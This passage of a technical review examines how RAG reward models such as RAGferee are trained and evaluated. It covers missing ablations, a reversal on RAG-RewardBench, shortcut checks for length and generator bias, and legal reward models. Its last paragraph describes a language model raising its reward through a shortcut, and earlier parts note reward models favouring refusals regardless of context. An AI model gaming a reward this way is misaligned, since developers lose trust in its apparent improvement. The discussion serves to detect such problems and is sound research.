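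The missing label changes which answers can be chosen. In the ferry example, answer C passes without that label even though its departure times are invented, so it can be the chosen answer against D, E or F. The reward model trained without context may therefore have learned from pairs whose chosen answer contained invented details.

The refusal results are easier to interpret. Dropping the factuality label didn't change the rule for unanswerable queries, so the missing context alone could explain the fall from 81.6% to 11.2%. The refusal subset accounts for almost half of the total drop. For faithfulness, either the missing context or the dropped label could be responsible.

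Two more runs would separate the effects:

| | Pairs built with the factuality label | Pairs built without it |
|---|---|---|
| Context in the input | 75.2% | No run |
| No context in the input | No run | 56.9% |

The run at the top right would measure how much the factuality label contributes. The one at the bottom left would show how well a reward model can perform on RAGferee's actual pairs using only the query and answer. It is also unclear whether the models trained without context were given it during the test. If they were, the unfamiliar input could have lowered their scores further.

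### No run without stratified sampling

The RAGferee paper has no run without stratified sampling, and neither does the RAGferee chapter of Coman's thesis. The results therefore can't show whether balancing the query types or the generator models helped.

Testing the balance between generators would take little compute, because the labelled answers already exist. A developer could draw 4,000 pairs without the discount and train the same four reward models on them in at most 32 GPU hours. Testing the selection of queries would require writing and labelling answers to a new random sample, which would take about 45 GPU hours for 5,000 queries.

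If two reward models disagree on 15% of ContextualJudgeBench's pairs, the standard error of the gap between their accuracies is about 0.9 points, so the benchmark could detect a gap of 2 points. Repeated runs would still be necessary, because two samples drawn by the same method also produce slightly different reward models. The comparison should include pairs in which both answers come from the same generator, because a reward model can't get those right by preferring particular generators.

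### The reversal on RAG-RewardBench

RAGferee did much worse on another RAG benchmark, *RAG-RewardBench* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). To build it, Jin and colleagues took queries from 18 datasets, retrieved documents with six search methods, and collected answers from 24 language models. Four commercial models rated the answers, and Jin and colleagues removed those on which the ratings disagreed. The benchmark contains 1,485 pairs, and the four models' preferences have a correlation of 0.84 with those of people.

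Coman and colleagues tested their reward models and four general ones on these pairs, first with the retrieved documents and then without them. Each range below covers four reward models.

| Pairs | General, with context | General, without | RAGferee, with context | RAGferee, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 67–71% | 59–63% | 63–67% | 55–62% |
| Harmlessness | 62–80% | 68–82% | 53–57% | 76–82% |
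| All | 67.3–74.1% | 64.1–70.0% | 59.2–63.1% | 63.3–69.2% |

The general models beat RAGferee, and RAGferee improved when the context was missing. Coman and colleagues argue that this happened because the benchmark mostly tests general preferences and its context is often irrelevant. They point out that the general models lost only about four points without the context.

The breakdown doesn't fit this explanation very well. On the helpfulness pairs, which make up about 63% of the benchmark, every reward model did worse without the context, and the general ones lost about 8 points. RAGferee's improvement comes entirely from the harmlessness pairs, which also kept the general models' overall loss small.

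Many of the harmlessness pairs define a good answer differently from RAGferee's factuality label, which rewards answers supported by the context even if the context is false or unsafe to repeat. Some of these pairs have harmful queries or private data in the documents, and the right answer avoids repeating that material. Others have false documents written by GPT-4o, and the right answer is the true one. On the pairs with false documents, RAGferee's models scored 37% to 48% with the context, which is below chance, and 66% to 72% without it.

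Even some ordinary pairs conflict with RAGferee's criteria. For a query about who wrote the film *Up*, the chosen answer names the writers correctly but cites a passage that doesn't mention them. By RAGferee's definition, the answer is unsupported and its citation is false, so a reward model trained on RAGferee's pairs should score it low.

Narrow training is probably part of the explanation too. RAGferee's models also trailed on the helpfulness pairs, where the context was useful. They were trained on one dataset of search queries with short passages, and its labels didn't cover whether citations were correct. On the benchmark's refusal pairs, the Skywork model scored 81% and RAGferee's models 66% to 72%, the reverse of their order on ContextualJudgeBench. None of these queries is answerable, so a reward model can do well simply by preferring refusals.

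Small score gaps on this benchmark mean little. Jin and colleagues had tested the same four general models, and their scores were 0.4 to 5 points away from Coman and colleagues' scores. The input format is a likely reason.

### RAGferee's own test pairs

On the 500 test pairs from RAGferee, the general reward models scored 47% to 57% and RAGferee's models scored 77% to 83%. A preference for lists or length hardly helped the general models on these pairs, so common style cues don't seem to separate RAGferee's chosen answers from its rejected ones.

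The result doesn't rule out that a reward model trained on RAGferee's pairs relies on less common cues. It could learn to penalise OLMo's style or reward reasoning text, though there is no reason to expect either from a general reward model. The near-chance scores of the reward models trained without context don't rule this out either, because their training pairs lacked the factuality label, so the models couldn't learn cues that correlate with it, such as length.

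The test pairs also come from the same judge and generators as the training pairs, so a reward model that learned DeepSeek-V3's mistakes would be marked correct for repeating them. With the error rates assumed earlier, even a perfect reward model would score only about 87%, so 83% may be near the limit of what can be measured with these labels. OpenGenAlign's test has the same limitation, since o3 labelled both its training and test data.

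All four base models also generated answers, so each reward model may favour answers from its own base model. The developer can check this for the reward model built on Qwen2.5-14B by comparing its accuracy on pairs where Qwen2.5-14B wrote the chosen answer with its accuracy on pairs where Qwen2.5-14B wrote the rejected one. The test set probably contains only about 34 pairs of the first kind and 28 of the second. With so few pairs, even a 15-point gap could be due to chance, so the developer should build several hundred more of these pairs from the unused labelled answers.

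### Checks for shortcuts

The checks below run from the cheapest to the most expensive. The first needs no reward model at all, so it belongs before training.

| Check | Result that signals trouble |
|---|---|
| Predict the chosen answer from its generator alone, then from its length alone | Clearly above 50% on pairs not used to fit the predictor |
| Train on identical pairs without the query or context | Accuracy close to that of the full reward model |
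| Swap in the context of another query | The same answer still wins |
| Split accuracy by query type and by generator pair | High when one generator wrote the chosen answer, low when the other did |
| Leave a family of generators out of training | A large drop on that family's answers |
| Rank several answers from one model | Close to guessing |

On 500 test pairs, random guessing will usually score below about 54%. RAGferee's generator-only baseline is close to this, at 54% to 55%. RAGferee doesn't report the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, so the length baseline is unknown.

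Invented sentences make answers longer, so a length baseline of 65% isn't proof of a problem. A useful next check is to compare the trained reward model's accuracy on pairs where the shorter answer is right with its accuracy on pairs where the longer one is. Accuracies of 95% and 55%, respectively, would mean that the model relies mostly on length. RM-Bench's hard pairs apply the same idea to style.

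An answer-only reward model is trained on the answers without the query or the context. If it scores 75% and the full reward model scores 82%, then 25 of the 32 points above chance (50%) can be gained from the answers alone. This comparison requires exactly the same pairs in both runs, which RAGferee's experiment did not use.

There is a cheaper version for a reward model that is already trained. Score each answer $y$ with $K$ randomly drawn queries $q_k$ and their contexts $c_k$, and take the average:

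$$\bar r(y) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} r(q_k, c_k, y).$$

This estimates the prompt-free reward, the part of the score that depends only on the answer. If ranking by $\bar r$ is nearly as accurate as ranking by the full score, the reward model's other inputs have little effect on its rankings. The estimate can be unreliable if training never included mismatched queries, so it is better for finding a problem than for ruling one out.

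Swapping contexts can add training pairs, and it can also test the reward model. The test scores a passing answer and a refusal with the right context, then again with the context of a different query on a similar subject. The refusal should score higher only with the wrong context. If 90% of passing answers beat the refusal with the right context and 80% still do with the wrong one, the reward model is mostly scoring attempts above refusals whether or not the context supports them. A few swapped contexts may contain the answer, so a judge should check for that first.

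Coman and colleagues removed the context at test time on only one benchmark, RAG-RewardBench, where one reward model's score rose by 42 points on one subset. The context clearly affects that model's scores, but this doesn't show that the model uses it correctly. Showing that would take a test where the right ranking is known both before and after the context is swapped.

**Query types and generator pairs.** Overall accuracy can hide how much a reward model's accuracy depends on which generator wrote the chosen answer. Suppose the model is right on 95% of pairs where generator A beats generator B and on 60% of pairs where B beats A. If both kinds of pair are equally common, its overall accuracy is 78%. The gap may come from a bias toward A's answers or from A's failures being subtler than B's.

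The ties that the pairing rule discarded help separate these explanations. When A and B both pass on the same query, neither should score much higher on average. If A's passing answers score 0.75 higher than B's over several hundred such ties, the reward model probably favours A's style. A's passing answers could still be slightly better, so a person should read a sample.

A reward model will eventually score answers from models that didn't exist when it was trained. Leaving a whole model family out of the training set tests this better than leaving out single generators, whose relatives stay in. About 38% of RAGferee's pairs have no answer from the six models that descend from Qwen, assuming the models behind the two answers in each pair were chosen independently. That leaves some 1,500 training pairs, which should be enough, since training on 1,000 was enough to beat the earlier models.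 A fair comparison needs a second reward model trained on 1,500 pairs from all generators, and neither reward model should be built on Qwen.

Testing the reward model on several answers to each query from one language model comes closest to how it is used in practice. A developer uses the language model to generate, say, 16 answers to each of several hundred queries, labels them with a judge that wasn't used to make the training pairs, and checks whether the reward model ranks the passing answers above the failing ones.

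Choosing among several answers is also harder than choosing between two. Most prompts in RewardBench 2 have one good answer and three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time. If scores follow a normal distribution, a reward model that is right on 80% of pairs will pick the good answer out of four about 61% of the time.

### Legal reward models

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) later applied a similar method to law, starting from 100 expert-written questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. It paired each question with six contexts. Three each contained the passage with the answer and nine distractors. The other three each contained ten distractors, none from the same part of the source book as the answer. This makes it less likely than in RAGferee's method that a remaining passage still answers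 the question.

Four language models answered every question in every context, and a judge labelled each of the 2,400 answers separately. For answerable questions, the pairing rule compares two answers on whether they attempt the question, then on faithfulness, correctness and completeness, in that order. The first criterion on which they differ decides which answer is chosen. For unanswerable questions, the rule considers only whether each answer refuses or attempts the question. The 3,600 comparisons gave 1,220 pairs.

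Franzone and colleagues also checked how much the pairs depended on the judge. They had four judges label all the answers and rebuilt the pairs from each set of labels. The rebuilt pairs kept 91.7% of the original preferences and reversed 1.2%. RAGferee has no such check. However, agreement among the judges doesn't show that lawyers would agree with them.

They trained language models with DPO and used the probability of an answer as its score. On 156 test pairs, Ministral-8B, an open-weight language model, gave these results:

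| Training pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.3% |
| ContextualJudgeBench | 67.6% |
| Legal | 61.9% |
| Both | 66.0% |
| Legal, with lengths balanced | 81.8% |
| Both, with legal lengths balanced | 84.9% |

The original legal pairs hardly helped. Franzone and colleagues attribute this to differences in length, since refusals are much shorter than attempted answers. DPO's training score sums the log-probabilities of the words in an answer, so each extra word usually lowers it. At an average of –0.5 per word, a 20-word refusal scores –10 and a 100-word answer scores –50. The team therefore rewrote refusals and bad answers to resemble good ones in length and structure, while keeping their original faults.

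The gain of about 20 points comes closest to a direct test of balancing in a reward model for RAG, but it concerns length rather than generators. A reward model with its own scoring layer also doesn't have this built-in link between length and score. The rewriting may have left traces too, and if the test pairs contain answers rewritten in the same way, a model could do well by recognising the rewriter's style. Testing on answers of similar length that were not rewritten would show whether this happened.

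Some of what the models learned carried over to American law. On yes-or-no questions about housing statutes, Ministral-8B improved from 54.2% to 70.4%. Before training, it answered "yes" almost every time and was right on only 0.3% of the questions whose answer was "no". Afterwards it was right on 74.2% of the "no" questions and 60.7% of the "yes" questions, which shows why accuracy should be split by answer type. These two figures imply about 67% overall, so they may come from a different sample. Two Qwen models gained only 2 to 3 points on the same questions. On bar exam questions, no model gained more than 4.3 points, which is well within the margin of error.

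These scores aren't comparable with RAGferee's 75.2%, because Franzone and colleagues trained on 1,600 of ContextualJudgeBench's pairs and kept the rest for testing.

### From ranking answers to writing them

A reward model can rank existing answers well and still be a poor guide for training. Coman and colleagues leave its use in reinforcement learning an open question. In his thesis, Coman writes that a language model aligned with such a reward model would "in principle" be more faithful to its context. Franzone and colleagues didn't test whether their trained models write better legal answers. *RAG-Reward* reports better answers from a language model trained against its reward model, but it built its pairs by comparing answers directly rather than from separate labels.

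Jin and colleagues found that reward models with higher accuracy on RAG-RewardBench also gave better results on RAG tasks when used to pick the best of several answers. If this holds for RAGferee, its low scores on the benchmark suggest that it would do worse at this. The relationship may be weaker for a reward model that scores answers supported by the context above those that rely on outside knowledge, especially on tasks where any true answer counts as correct.

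A direct test would be to train two copies of a language model, one against a RAGferee reward model and the other against a general reward model, with the same queries and number of steps. A judge from another developer would then label both models' answers for eligibility and factuality, and people would label a sample. The developer should also track how often each model refuses answerable queries and how much text it copies from the context. If the reward keeps rising while the share of passing answers stalls or falls, the language model has learned to raise its reward through a shortcut that the test pairs didn't expose.
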